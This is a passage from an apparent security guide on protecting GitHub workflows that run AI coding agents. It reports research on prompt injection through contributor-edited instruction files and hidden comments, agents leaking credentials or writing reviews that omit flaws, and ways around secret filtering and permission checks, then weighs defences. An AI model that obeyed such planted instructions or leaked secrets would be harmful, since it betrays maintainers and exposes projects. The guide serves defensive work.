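16⁷ = 268,435,456 combinations.

The first seven characters of a commit hash are enough to avoid accidental matches, but a determined person could create a second commit with the same seven. Maintainers should use all 40 characters.

With this fix, the maintainer has to copy a SHA for each approval and approve again after each new commit. NVIDIA reduces the work by letting copy-pr-bot proceed without a comment when verified NVIDIA contributors have signed every commit. The maintainer also has to copy the SHA of the version they read. If a new commit arrives after they read the code and they copy the newest SHA from a refreshed page, they approve code they haven't read.

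When a maintainer submits a review on GitHub, the event contains both their comment and the SHA of the commit they were viewing, so they don't have to copy the SHA themselves. BoostSecurity recommends using this event instead of an ordinary comment. But as adnanthekhan points out, a workflow triggered by a review on a fork's pull request gets no secrets and can't write to the repository. An agent in that workflow would have no model key. The event is more useful to a GitHub App that runs on its own server with its own credentials.

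A privileged workflow can instead look up the approval itself. GitHub's repair of dependabot-core, the project that contains Dependabot's code, is an example. Maintainers started a build by hand and gave it a pull request's number. The workflow checked that the pull request had an approval before fetching the code, but in one run the two steps were almost 19 seconds apart. GitHub changed the workflow to read the approval and the latest SHA in a single request, and to stop if the code it then fetches has a different SHA. The fix relies on a repository setting that withdraws approvals when the contributor pushes again, so even a corrected spelling mistake needs another review.

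Issues and comments have no SHA, so a workflow needs to keep a copy of their text that nobody can edit. GitHub's event already contains an issue's title and body as they were when the event triggered the workflow. A workflow author can save both to a file for the agent to read, which also keeps a stranger's words out of the maintainers' instructions.

The agent then doesn't receive later corrections, and it receives the earlier discussion only if the workflow collects that separately. The copy is made at the trigger, so it also includes any edit the author made after the maintainer stopped reading. For an agent with broad rights, it is safer for the maintainer to write the task in their own words, though this takes longer than assigning the stranger's issue.

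An issue's text can still be edited after a label or reaction marks it as approved. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a system that hides untrusted content from agents. A maintainer can make a stranger's issue visible to an agent by adding an approval label or a thumbs-up, but the post doesn't explain whether a later edit cancels that approval. Maintainers should test this before relying on these approvals.

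**A timestamp check must stop the run when data is missing.** A workflow that can't do any of the above may have to compare timestamps. Stopping when one is missing would have prevented the Jupyter failure. It will also occasionally stop a run because GitHub is slow to respond or has changed its data format, and a maintainer will have to find out why.

The check still fails if a contributor can falsify the times it compares. GitHub Security Lab examined branch-deploy, a GitHub action that lets maintainers deploy a pull request by commenting on it. The action rejected any commit dated later than the comment, but contributors can give their commits any date they like. A backdated commit passed because no data was missing and its date was earlier than the comment. Projects that required an approving review were safe, because a new commit withdrew the approval and the action then refused to deploy.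 In March 2025, GitHub added a deployment confirmation feature to the action.

Timestamps from the platform can also be wrong. BoostSecurity found that a maintainer could turn off a branch's protection, push a commit and turn the protection back on without changing the "last updated" time that GitHub reported for the rule. A tool that certified source code history relied on that timestamp. GitHub corrected the error in July 2025, but Red Hat had good reason to reject time comparisons as too fragile when it designed its own fix.

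### What Fernlog changes

When a maintainer labels a pull request, GitHub's event includes the latest SHA at the time. Fernlog's maintainers could keep the label and have the workflow fetch exactly that commit. This would close the gap after 10:02 but not the two minutes before it. The review agent's app could also still write to the code.

They replace the label with a comment that contains the full SHA. Before the agent starts, the workflow checks that the commenter has write access and that the SHA matches the pull request's latest commit. It then fetches that commit by its SHA and logs the SHA. If any lookup fails or returns nothing, the run stops. A contributor who pushes six times may now need six approvals, so the maintainers usually wait until a change has settled before they ask for a review.

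The SHA doesn't cover the pull request's title, description or comments, which people can edit without making a commit. The workflow therefore gives the agent the title and description from the event and leaves out the comments. The maintainer who approved the commit had a chance to read all the code the agent will review, but may have overlooked a sentence in it that the agent takes as an instruction.

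## Keep contributed text from being obeyed as instructions

A maintainer now approves the exact commit that Fernlog's review agent works on, but that approval doesn't make the contributor's words safe for a model to read.

A flaw in Claude Code Action let a stranger's code run even when the identity check worked correctly. The action fetched the contributor's version of the code, which could include a `.mcp.json` file listing tool servers for the agent, and turned on every server in that file. According to OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), a stranger could open a pull request containing such a file, wait for a privileged user to start the agent, and have their own code run with access to the workflow's secrets. No check on the privileged user's account would have stopped this, because that user was entitled to start the agent.

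### Two routes from a contribution to the model

The more familiar route is the text in titles, descriptions and comments that the workflow gives the model as material for its task. Wiz found that every AI action it reviewed put such text into its prompts. The security company Aikido described the same pattern in December 2025 and found it in Google's Gemini CLI repository, which Google patched within four days.

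The other route is an instruction file, which many projects keep to tell coding agents how to build the code, which style to follow and what to look for in a review. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, Codex reads `AGENTS.md` and Gemini CLI reads `GEMINI.md`. Maintainers write these files for the agent to obey.

The harness finds instruction files by name and location, without checking who wrote them. When an agent reviews a pull request, the checkout step often puts a merged copy of the code, including the contributor's change, in the working directory. A contributor who adds or edits `CLAUDE.md` in that change can therefore write some of the agent's instructions. Isbarov and colleagues found that all three tools loaded instruction files as the operator's instructions before the agent looked at the pull request. Claude Code Action even instructed the model to "always read and follow" `CLAUDE.md`.

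An instruction file can steer the agent without any of the fork's code running, which weakens the protection maintainers expect from the `pull_request` trigger.

### How GitInject tested both routes

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to find out which of these attacks work in a real pipeline. For each run, their software creates a public GitHub repository and adds a workflow, its secrets and the attack text. It then triggers the event, waits for the workflow to finish, records the outcome and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for every run.

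The researchers tried eleven named attacks on five workflows from four providers: two built on Claude Code Action, and one each on Codex action, Google's run-gemini-cli and the coding agent Cline. They ran each attack five times against every model they tested it on. For most attacks, a program checked GitHub for the result, such as a comment containing a stolen token. Attacks that only get a reviewer to leave out a flaw produce no such trace, so a language model judged those reviews and the researchers checked each verdict by hand.

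There were 23 combinations of attack and workflow, because not every attack applies to every workflow and one attack covers two different credentials. The table shows how many succeeded against at least one model.

| Aim of the attack | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Cline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the agent to reveal a credential | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 5 of 10 |
| Get a reviewer to overlook a flaw | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Not tested | 5 of 6 |
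| Find out about private repositories | 0 of 1 | Not tested | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Run up the project's bill | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |
| **Total** | **3 of 7** | **5 of 5** | **5 of 8** | **2 of 3** | **15 of 23** |

These totals can't be used to rank the providers, because the researchers tried different attacks on each workflow, against different models. Sorting the same 23 combinations by route is more informative. Attacks through instruction files succeeded in all 7 combinations, while attacks through ordinary text succeeded in 4 of 12. The other 4 combinations are the attacks on the project's bill, which also arrive as ordinary text but work differently.

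An attack on the bill asks the agent to do more of its normal work, so the model has no suspicious instruction to refuse. A pull request description can hold 65,536 characters, or about 22,100 tokens, the pieces of text by which providers charge. At the prices that Isbarov and colleagues used for Claude Opus 4.7, reading that description once and writing a reply of the maximum length they allowed would cost

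22,100 × $5 ÷ 1,000,000 + 32,000 × $25 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.91.

The measured cost was $1.11 because the action resends the conversation to the model at each turn. Even a refusal cost $0.32. A hundred such pull requests would cost the project between $32 and $111, unless GitHub or a spending limit stopped them first. A workflow can cap the length of the text before calling the model, but this would reject some long, legitimate pull requests.

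### Why the same words worked in a file

The clearest evidence comes from runs that changed only the location of the text. One attack targeted the Gemini workflow's model key. None of the three Gemini models revealed the key in any run when the request for it was in the pull request's description, but all three revealed it in every run when the same request was in `GEMINI.md`.

The exact wording seems to matter less than where the text appears. Isbarov and colleagues had a model write ten paraphrases for each of two attacks and ran them once each against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 worked in `CLAUDE.md` and none worked in a pull request description. This was a small check on one model and one workflow, but it makes it unlikely that the difference was due to a lucky choice of words.

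Here are the results for each model, leaving out the attacks on the bill and the runs with Cline:

| Model | Attacks in ordinary text that worked | Attacks in instruction files that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
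| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every attack in ordinary text, but seven obeyed the instruction files. Isbarov and colleagues think providers have paid attention to attacks in ordinary text, which public reports had described. An instruction file is harder to defend because the model is supposed to obey it. A model that distrusted every line of `CLAUDE.md` would also ignore the project's real conventions.

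Newer models may still help. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused attacks that older models from the same companies obeyed. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini in the study, obeyed both attacks it was given. The researchers don't know whether capability, training or the system prompt made the difference, and two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend. A maintainer shouldn't count on the next release to fix the problem.

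### A review that leaves out the flaw

Some of these attacks steal nothing and run no command. In one, the pull request adds code that compares a secret token with the value a visitor sends. The comparison stops at the first wrong byte, so the time it takes can reveal how many bytes were right.

A 32-byte token has 256³² = 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to guess. Someone who can work out one byte at a time needs at most

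32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses.

Claude found this flaw when the pull request contained no instruction file. After the researchers added a `CLAUDE.md` that put such comparisons outside the review's scope, Claude wrote that the code handled token comparison appropriately, and it raised only issues unrelated to security.

A maintainer would find this hard to notice, because the review looks normal and the run's log contains no forbidden command. Taking away the agent's shell wouldn't help. It would be a mistake to treat such a review as a security check, and Isbarov and colleagues find no easy fix in the workflow itself. A project can turn off automated review for outsiders' contributions, or have a person review whatever the agent approves.

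### Who could start these attacks

The study assumes an outsider who can open a pull request from a fork, but the workflow's trigger affects whether the job can access its secrets. To give the Gemini job its secrets, the researchers replaced `pull_request` with `pull_request_target`, which Google documents with a security warning. They left the Claude and Codex review workflows on `pull_request`.

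Under that trigger, GitHub would normally withhold the model key from a fork's pull request, and both actions reject callers without write access by default. The Claude and Codex results therefore apply most directly to workflows that, like Fernlog's review agent, give secrets to the job and let a trusted account start the agent on an outsider's code.

An attack's success can depend on which account starts it. In one case, a language model suggested that text in a failed test's log could mislead an agent that repairs broken builds. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but it failed from an outside fork. There, the workflow never started the agent because GitHub omits a piece of event data that the workflow requires.

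Isbarov and colleagues also wrote review workflows for GitLab and for Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, and tried two attacks on each, with Claude Code as the agent. The instruction-file attack also worked on GitLab. One route gave the same result on GitHub and GitLab but a different result on Hugging Face, so the platform can change the outcome. The researchers didn't test GitLab's own agent product, Duo, or other pipeline systems such as Jenkins and Bitbucket Pipelines.

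The main sample's eleven chosen attacks can show that a workflow is vulnerable but can't show that it is safe, since an untested attack might work. Five identical results per model show that an outcome was repeatable in that setup but don't measure how often it would occur across real projects. Vendors also keep changing their models and actions, so maintainers should treat each result as specific to the versions tested.

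### Why simulators missed attacks that worked

Researchers often test agents in simulators, which imitate the agents' tools instead of running them. This is faster and safer than starting a real workflow, but the simulator has to reproduce whatever the attack depends on.

Isbarov and colleagues prepared ten tasks and adapted them for the simulators AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. Six tasks depended on things that exist only on a live runner, such as a token that the checkout step had saved to a file. Two depended on actions that a real sandbox blocks, and two were controls that a simulator should handle correctly. Pairing each task with five models and two kinds of work for the agent made 100 combinations. The researchers could compare 69 of them across all three simulators and a live run.

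Of the 69 channels, 14 succeeded when run live. AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14, while InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all of them. A common reason for the misses was that the simulated shell returned nothing when the agent looked for a credential, so the simulator recorded a failure even if the model had obeyed.

A simulator can miss every successful attack and still agree with the live results most of the time. Suppose it predicts that every attack will fail:

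| | Attack succeeded live | Attack failed live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator predicted success | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulator predicted failure | 14 | 55 | 69 |

Its agreement with the live runs is

(0 + 55) ÷ 69 = 79.7%,

but its detection rate is

0 ÷ 14 = 0%.

A simulator that predicts every attack will fail is right only about the attacks that do fail. If only one attack in a hundred worked, it would be right 99% of the time without catching any successful attacks. A maintainer who sees an accuracy figure for a security test should ask how many successful attacks it caught.

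The estimate for AgentDojo is rough because it is based on only 14 successes. The paper uses Wilson intervals, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion. For 10 misses out of 14, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 88%. This interval may be too narrow because several channels share a task or a model, so they aren't fully independent.

An earlier version of the paper compared only AgentDojo and counted 80 live successes among 100 combinations. The later version counts 14 and leaves out 31 combinations. That omission alone can't explain the drop, so the researchers must also have counted some outcomes differently, and figures from the two versions shouldn't be mixed.

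The comparison shows that a clean simulator result is weak evidence that a particular pipeline is safe. None of these simulators was designed to reproduce a GitHub runner, so the comparison doesn't show that they are bad at what they were built for.

### What each defence covers and costs

Isbarov and colleagues tested some defences by repeating nine of the attacks alongside five ordinary review tasks, such as spotting missing tests or outdated documentation. The ordinary tasks matter because a defence can stop every attack by making the agent useless. They didn't test loading instruction files from the main branch, filtering hidden text or separating data from instructions, so the case for those three is based on how they work and on vendors' experience, not on a measured success rate.

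| Defence | What it can stop | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load instruction files only from the main branch | Guidance that a contributor adds or changes in a pull request | Ordinary text, and configuration files that the workflow overlooks | A pull request can't test its own changes to the guidance |
| Filter hidden text | Instructions that the agent can read but a person can't easily see | Visible instructions and new ways of hiding text | Some legitimate text disappears |
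| Separate data from instructions | Some confusion between the task and the text being processed | A model that follows the text anyway | Extra workflow code |
| Require approval before a run | Every effect of the agent until somebody approves | Every effect after approval | Contributors wait and maintainers spend time |
| Accept only trusted authors | Pull requests from outsiders | Text by outsiders that a trusted author includes | Outsiders get no automated review |
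| Remove shell commands | Attacks that need those commands | Misleading reviews and misuse of other tools | The agent may be unable to run tests |

### Load instruction files only from the main branch

An outsider can't change the main branch until a maintainer merges their work. If the harness loads its instruction files from that branch, the contributor's `CLAUDE.md` is just another changed file for the agent to review. The agent may still read and follow it, but the harness no longer presents it as guidance from the maintainers, and the outcome of the paired tests depended on that presentation.

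Anthropic applied part of this repair to the flaw at the start of this section. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, version 1.0.74 of Claude Code Action restores `.mcp.json` and the `.claude/` folder from the base branch (the branch the pull request would merge into) before Claude Code starts. The entry doesn't list a top-level `CLAUDE.md`, so maintainers can't assume that the action restores it too.

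For workflows that run with the project's secrets, Anthropic recommends checking out the base branch at the top of the working directory, which is safer than relying on a list of restored files. If the agent needs the contributor's files, the workflow can put them in a subfolder and give the agent access to it. Anthropic also warns that Claude Code Base Action, the simpler component that some projects call directly, doesn't restore any configuration.

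Deleting every Markdown file before the review would also remove the three instruction files, but it would hide ordinary documentation changes from the agent and miss other formats. Gemini CLI can load custom commands from TOML files, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test those as attack routes, but they point out that vendors decide which files an agent treats as instructions and keep adding more. A complete blocklist can therefore become outdated with the next release.

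GitHub does the opposite with its own reviewer. In July 2026, it switched Copilot code review to reading instructions from the head branch, which contains the proposed change, instead of the base branch (GitHub, 2026). This lets developers test new guidance before merging it. The switch covers `AGENTS.md` and agent skills, and GitHub also made the reviewer read `CLAUDE.md` and `GEMINI.md`.

This is convenient among colleagues but risky when the author is a stranger. GitHub's documentation describes the rule for pull requests in general and mentions no exception for forks. Copilot's reviews don't count towards required approvals by default, and a firewall limits its network access, so a misled reviewer can do less damage, but it could still fail to report a flaw. A project that has configured Copilot to approve changes should make sure Copilot's approval is never enough to merge an outsider's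 work.

Claude Code's folder-trust prompt is separate from this defence and isn't meant to protect against a malicious pull request. In a reply quoted in Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability*, Anthropic explained that trusting a folder also covers configuration that somebody later checks out from another branch. A maintainer who fetches a pull request into a trusted folder on their own computer therefore needs to read its configuration first.

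### Filter hidden text

GitHub displays a formatted version of an issue, but the agent may receive the source text. An outsider can hide instructions in source text that the page doesn't display, such as an HTML comment. A maintainer could then read the whole page and approve the issue without seeing those instructions.

Claude Code Action removes HTML comments, invisible characters, hidden attributes, image descriptions and link titles. It also converts encoded characters to a standard form and blanks out GitHub tokens. Most issues lose little useful content, though a bug report may lose a useful description of a screenshot.

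This filter brings what the model reads closer to what the maintainer saw, which makes human approval more meaningful. It doesn't check whether the remaining text is safe, so visible instructions still pass through. A workflow couldn't apply the same filter to source code, because a reviewer may need to examine comments and unusual characters. Anthropic warns that people may find new ways to hide text and recommends reading the raw content from outsiders before the agent does.

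On public repositories, Claude Code Action's `include_comments_by_actor` setting can also limit whose comments reach the model. This removes more than a text filter does, but it can also remove an outsider's explanation of how to reproduce the bug.

### Separate data from instructions

A separate file or a clearly marked block can keep an outsider's text apart from the maintainers' task. Researchers have developed stronger forms of this separation, including spotlighting, which marks or transforms untrusted text, and StruQ, which trains a model to distinguish the task from the untrusted text in a structured prompt.

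This is worth doing for ordinary text because it removes an easy source of confusion, but it still relies on the model to respect the boundary. Isbarov and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people attacked AI agents, and conclude that models can't yet reliably recognise malicious instructions by their content.

Separating instructions from contributed text helps even less when the instruction file comes from the contributor's branch. The harness has already treated that file as instructions, so a clearer boundary would only make the agent obey it more consistently. The workflow has to load instruction files from a trusted branch before separating instructions from other text.

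### Require approval before a run

GitHub can make an outside contributor's workflow wait until a maintainer approves it. This covers more kinds of attack than any filter, because if the maintainer refuses, the agent never starts and can't reveal a credential, write a misleading review or spend the project's money.

Isbarov and colleagues don't report an attack success rate for requiring approval, because they studied agents that respond to every contribution automatically. Requiring approval makes this a different service, in which the agent runs only after a person has inspected the contribution. The agent can't be attacked before approval because it isn't running. Once it runs, the results for automatic runs apply again, because approval doesn't limit what the agent can do or remove malicious instructions from the text.

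That is a fair reason not to put approval in the same table as a text filter, but many projects can still use approval because they can wait a few hours for a review. The protection depends on what the maintainer reads, and a quick look at the code may miss an instruction file or a hidden comment. If the maintainer has to read everything closely first, the agent saves them less work.

An advisory agent can comment but can't merge, so a person makes the final decision. But it can still run automatically, so it can reveal a credential or mislead the person who reads its review.

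### A safer checkout for Fernlog

Fernlog's maintainers change the review workflow so that it checks out the main branch at the top of the working directory and the approved commit in a subfolder. The agent reads its instructions from the main branch. If a pull request changes a known instruction or configuration file, the workflow skips the agent and flags the change for a maintainer to review by hand. This will delay some harmless corrections to `CLAUDE.md`, but these are rare.

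The workflow also filters the title and description and saves them in a file separate from the maintainers' instructions. The maintainers keep the approval step and read the description's source text before using it. They treat the agent's review as a list of possible problems, never as evidence that the code is safe, and somebody still reads every change to security-sensitive code.

The triage agent needs fewer changes. It works from the main branch, so a stranger who opens an issue can't supply an instruction file. The maintainers filter the issue's text, keep it separate from the task and cap its length, though a visible instruction can still get through.

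## Limit the credentials the agent can reach

Fernlog's filters make the triage agent harder to mislead, but the maintainers still assume that someone will succeed. They can work out in advance what a misled agent could do with its account, which Wiz calls the blast radius.

A misled agent can do harm without revealing any secrets. Microsoft found an example in a fork of a large open-source documentation project. The fork used an agent to answer new issues, and the agent could search the repository, read its files and open pull requests. Somebody opened an issue disguised as a feature request, and the agent responded by proposing a change that would have run hidden code in readers' browsers. The change would have taken effect only if merged, and Microsoft believes the person was using the fork for practice. Giving the agent fewer tools would have helped here, but hiding the project's secrets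 wouldn't have.

When an agent reveals a credential to an outsider, the outsider can use it from their own computer without going through a model that might refuse. The damage depends on which credentials the job had.

### The credentials in a run

| Credential | Why the job has it | What an outsider could do with it | How long it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow token | GitHub gives one to every job | Anything the job's permissions allow in this repository | Until the job ends or the token expires |
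| Model key | The harness needs it to call the model | Use the model at the project's expense | Until somebody revokes it |
| Cloud login file | An earlier step signed in to a cloud service | Anything the cloud account is allowed to do | Depends on the type of login |
| Identity token | The job has permission to request one | Exchange it for another credential, such as an app's installation token | Briefly, but the credential it buys may last longer |

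Cloud login files are easy to overlook because they don't appear among the workflow's secrets. Wiz lists login steps for Google Cloud, AWS, Azure and container registries that write such files, and says the credentials often give access to a project's infrastructure. Models are also less careful with these files. In one of Wiz's tests, a triage workflow needed a login file to use Gemini through Google Cloud. An ordinary-looking request in an issue led Gemini to collect the file's contents. Gemini refused to post them in a new issue but printed them in the workflow's log.

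In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did recognise the secret in a file, but only after reading the file. Because the workflow's author had turned on full output, the log already contained what the model had read. Declining to repeat a secret doesn't protect it if the harness has already published it.

### How a read-only job gets write access

Claude Code Action's default workflow gives its job read access to code, issues, pull requests and the results of other runs. It also grants `id-token: write`, which lets the job ask GitHub for an identity token, a signed statement of which workflow is running in which repository. Despite its name, this permission doesn't let the job write to the repository. Outside services accept the token as proof of identity, so the project doesn't have to store a password for each of them. A reviewer who overlooks this permission could easily conclude that the agent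 can't change anything.

RyotaK describes how the action uses this token to get a stronger one:

1. Job → GitHub: a request for an identity token
2. GitHub → job: a signed token that names the workflow and the repository
3. Job → Anthropic's server: the identity token
4. Anthropic's server → job: an installation token for the Claude GitHub App
5. Job → repository: changes to code, issues, pull requests or workflow files

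The permissions in the workflow file limit only the workflow token, not the installation token, so the job's access is the union of what its credentials allow:

{read code, issues and pull requests} ∪ {write code, issues, pull requests and workflow files}

Tightening the workflow token changes very little if the maintainer leaves the exchange in place, because the second set makes the first almost irrelevant.

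The credentials for the first step were in the agent's environment, so an outsider who got the agent to reveal them could carry out the exchange themselves. Anthropic's server would verify that the identity token is genuine. That check establishes which workflow the request comes from, but not whose instructions the workflow is following, so the server is another confused deputy.

The exchange spares developers from registering an app and storing its key, but a workflow that only reads and comments can do without it. The maintainer can instead pass the workflow token to the action explicitly and remove `id-token: write`. If the job also signs in to a cloud service with an identity token, removing that permission will break the login, and the maintainer will need to move it to another job or find another way for the agent to reach its model.

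### What three groups of researchers exposed

Three sets of findings from 2026 show which credentials agents have revealed in practice and why the existing protections failed.

In April, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control, which he developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes tests on three products that read titles, issues and comments on GitHub. The attack also used GitHub comments or commits to send out the stolen credentials, so the attacker needed no server.

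Microsoft published its case study of Claude Code Action in June. In July, Elad Meged of Novee Security reported on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he tested them on the vendors' own repositories, in their default configurations.

| Research | Product | What the agent exposed | Vendor's severity | Fix |
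|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control | Claude Code Security Review | Model key and workflow token | 9.4, Critical | Anthropic blocked one tool |
| Comment and Control | Google's run-gemini-cli | Model key | Not stated | Google added warnings to the system prompt |
| Comment and Control | GitHub's Copilot coding agent | Four credentials, including the workflow token | No score; "architectural limitation" | Not stated |
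| Microsoft | Claude Code Action | Model key, and potentially others | Not stated | Claude Code 2.1.128 refuses to read certain system files |
| Novee | Claude Code Action | GitHub and Anthropic credentials | 6.0, Medium, for the last finding | Several patches, the last in Claude Code 2.1.163 |
| Novee | Gemini CLI | Secrets in the harness's environment | 10.0, Critical | New rules for trusted folders and allowed tools, in version 0.39.1 |
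| Novee | Codex | Control of a later, more privileged stage | Not stated | OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs |

Some of these attacks would not have worked for a stranger acting alone. The sample workflow in Anthropic's *claude-code-security-review* runs under `pull_request`, which normally withholds secrets from forks, so a public project that copied it unchanged would have exposed its model key only to people who could push a branch. Copilot starts only after a maintainer assigns it the issue. Meged's tests are harder to dismiss because he used each vendor's own settings on that vendor's own project.

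### Clean commands, uncleaned harness

When an agent runs a shell command, the harness starts it as a child process, a separate program that inherits a copy of the harness's environment variables. These often include secrets, so vendors remove the secrets from the copy so that the command has no key to print. The harness keeps its own variables because it needs the model key for the next request.

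This protection fails if the agent has another way to read the harness's environment. In Comment and Control, Copilot's shell commands got a filtered environment but could still read the parent process's environment variables, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Novee found the same weakness in Gemini CLI.

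Anthropic had gone further. Its action could run shell commands in a sandbox with cleaned environment variables, and it turned on the cleaning automatically if the workflow admitted people without write access. Microsoft calls this a solid defence and left it on for the test. But Claude Code's file-reading tool ran inside the harness rather than in a sandboxed child process, so it could open a system file containing the harness's environment variables. Microsoft reported this on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May by blocking the tool from opening that file and several like it.

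Two other safeguards failed in the same test. The model would probably have refused a plain request for a key, so the researchers presented the task as something else. GitHub's secret scanner recognises credentials by their format, so it missed the key, which the model had altered before printing. Such a scanner is useful when somebody pastes a key into an issue by accident, but it is much weaker against an agent that can rewrite the key first.

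Microsoft's researchers first let a frontier model explore the running machine for an hour, and it found nothing they could use. They found the flaw after giving a model the action's source code and directing its search. If a maintainer spends an afternoon trying to trick an agent and fails, that doesn't tell them much about whether its secrets are safe.

Products from three companies had a version of this problem, so one developer's carelessness is unlikely to explain it. Removing secrets from the environment of child processes is still worthwhile, but it works only if commands can't inspect the harness and every tool that runs inside the harness has its own limits. A maintainer can't easily verify either condition. Keeping valuable secrets out of the job protects them without relying on those conditions.

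### Approved commands and approved websites

Meged attributes his findings to one part of a harness approving something and a later part relying on that approval in circumstances it didn't cover. For example, a harness may approve a command that looks harmless because it only reads a file, then publish the agent's output by default, which can expose a secret in that file.

Meged's three rounds with Claude Code show how this happens. According to Witts, Anthropic had 23 checks against harmful commands. One check treated an option of an approved command as ordinary text, but the command started the program that the option named. Anthropic fixed this and removed the agent's access to the shell. Meged then got secrets out through commands that the harness approved automatically because they only read data. After the next fix, he used Hugging Face.

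OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains the mistake behind the last round. Claude Code's web fetch tool could visit any page on Hugging Face without asking, including an attacker's pages, and the site's public download counters were enough to leak a secret. Whoever approved the site presumably thought of it as a place to read documentation.

RyotaK found a similar problem in a command that displays a GitHub issue. The command also accepted a web address, so a misled agent could have used it to send data to an outside server. Anthropic added a wrapper that accepts only an issue number. This is a better fix than a list of forbidden addresses, because the agent never needed an address to do its job.

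Maintainers using Gemini CLI could list the shell commands that the agent was allowed to run. But in the mode that approves tool calls automatically, Gemini CLI ignored the details of the list, so an agent allowed to run one harmless command could run any command. Google's advisory, published by OSV, says this mattered most for workflows that triage issues filed by strangers, where Google recommended a strict list.

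Google's advisory covers a second flaw, in which Gemini CLI automatically trusted whatever folder it ran in and loaded settings from it. Google credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security with reporting the issue. The 10.0 rating applies to the whole advisory. Workflows normally download the latest Gemini CLI, but a workflow that specifies a version keeps the flaw until somebody updates that version. Google warns that some workflows may fail silently after the update because they relied on the old behaviour.

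In the Codex finding, two workflow stages shared a folder. A misled agent in the first stage could write an `AGENTS.md` file there, and the second stage, which had more permissions, loaded it as trusted instructions. Running the stages in isolated jobs prevents this, provided the first job can't pass the file to the second. Loading instruction files from the main branch is not enough if an agent can edit them before the next one reads them.

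The severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws matters most to a given project. The Hugging Face flaw has a score of 6.0 (Medium) under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but Intruder, a security company that tracks published flaws, also lists a score of 9.1 (Critical) under version 3.1. The lower score is based on an attack that needs some user involvement and only lets the attacker read data, while the higher one is based on an attack that needs no user and also lets the attacker change data. A pipeline agent runs without a person watching, so the higher score is closer to a maintainer's situation with respect to user involvement.

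### Who should have prevented this

Guan complains that the vendors fixed his examples without changing the design. He told SecurityWeek that Anthropic had blocked one tool instead of giving the reviewer only the tools it needs. Google had added warnings to its system prompt but left the agent's capabilities unchanged. He thinks the attack on Anthropic's product would still work in principle with different wording, though he didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix.

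Meged told Help Net Security that Anthropic's fixes weren't lazy and that each one closed the hole he had reported. But he could also see from each fix where the new boundary was, and so where to look next. He argues that paying a bounty for every bypass lets a vendor treat a recurring weakness as a series of separate bugs. RyotaK's count of about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system also suggests a recurring weakness, though it doesn't show how many would have worked in a pipeline.

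The bounties don't correspond well to severity. Anthropic paid Guan $100 for a flaw it rated 9.4, and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total for flaws it rated 7.8.

The second complaint is that the vendors kept quiet about the flaw. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of them published an advisory for Comment and Control or requested a CVE number, the public identifier that scanning tools use to recognise a known flaw. Guan had reported the problem to Anthropic in October 2025, six months before he published it. A project that had pinned an action to a specific version, as security guides often recommend, had no obvious way to learn that it needed to update.

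The vendors have since been more open about other findings. Google published the Gemini CLI advisory on 24 April, and Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists a CVE number for it. Anthropic's Hugging Face flaw received a CVE number in June, although eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* notes that several patches came first. These entries don't cover Guan's findings, so his complaint about those still stands.

The vendors reply that some of these products were never meant to process text from strangers. Anthropic states in the readme for *claude-code-security-review* that the action is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. It tells maintainers to require approval for all outside contributors. GitHub called the Copilot finding a known architectural limitation. Anthropic also told users in its September 2025 documentation that Claude Code has only the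 permissions they grant it and that they are responsible for reviewing commands before approving them.

The readme's warning is a reasonable defence for that one action, because a maintainer who reads it knows what to avoid. The defence would be stronger if the warning clearly predated Guan's report, but The Next Web reports that Anthropic updated the security section of its documentation afterwards. Maintainers who had already installed the action had little reason to read it again.

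The general statement about user responsibility fits a programmer at a keyboard better than a pipeline, where nobody reviews a command before it runs. By June 2026, Anthropic's advice included not piping untrusted content directly to Claude. But a triage agent can hardly do its job without receiving untrusted content directly, and Anthropic ran one on its own repository.

The vendors' argument is weakest for Novee's findings. Meged used default configurations, and for Gemini CLI he used the settings Google recommended for untrusted input. A maintainer who followed all the documentation would still have been exposed. Vendors are responsible for enforcing the limits they let users set, but maintainers still decide which credentials to put in the job and must replace them when a limit fails.

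### Taking credentials out of the job

None of the following measures depends on the model recognising an attack. Each one leaves something open, so a project needs several.

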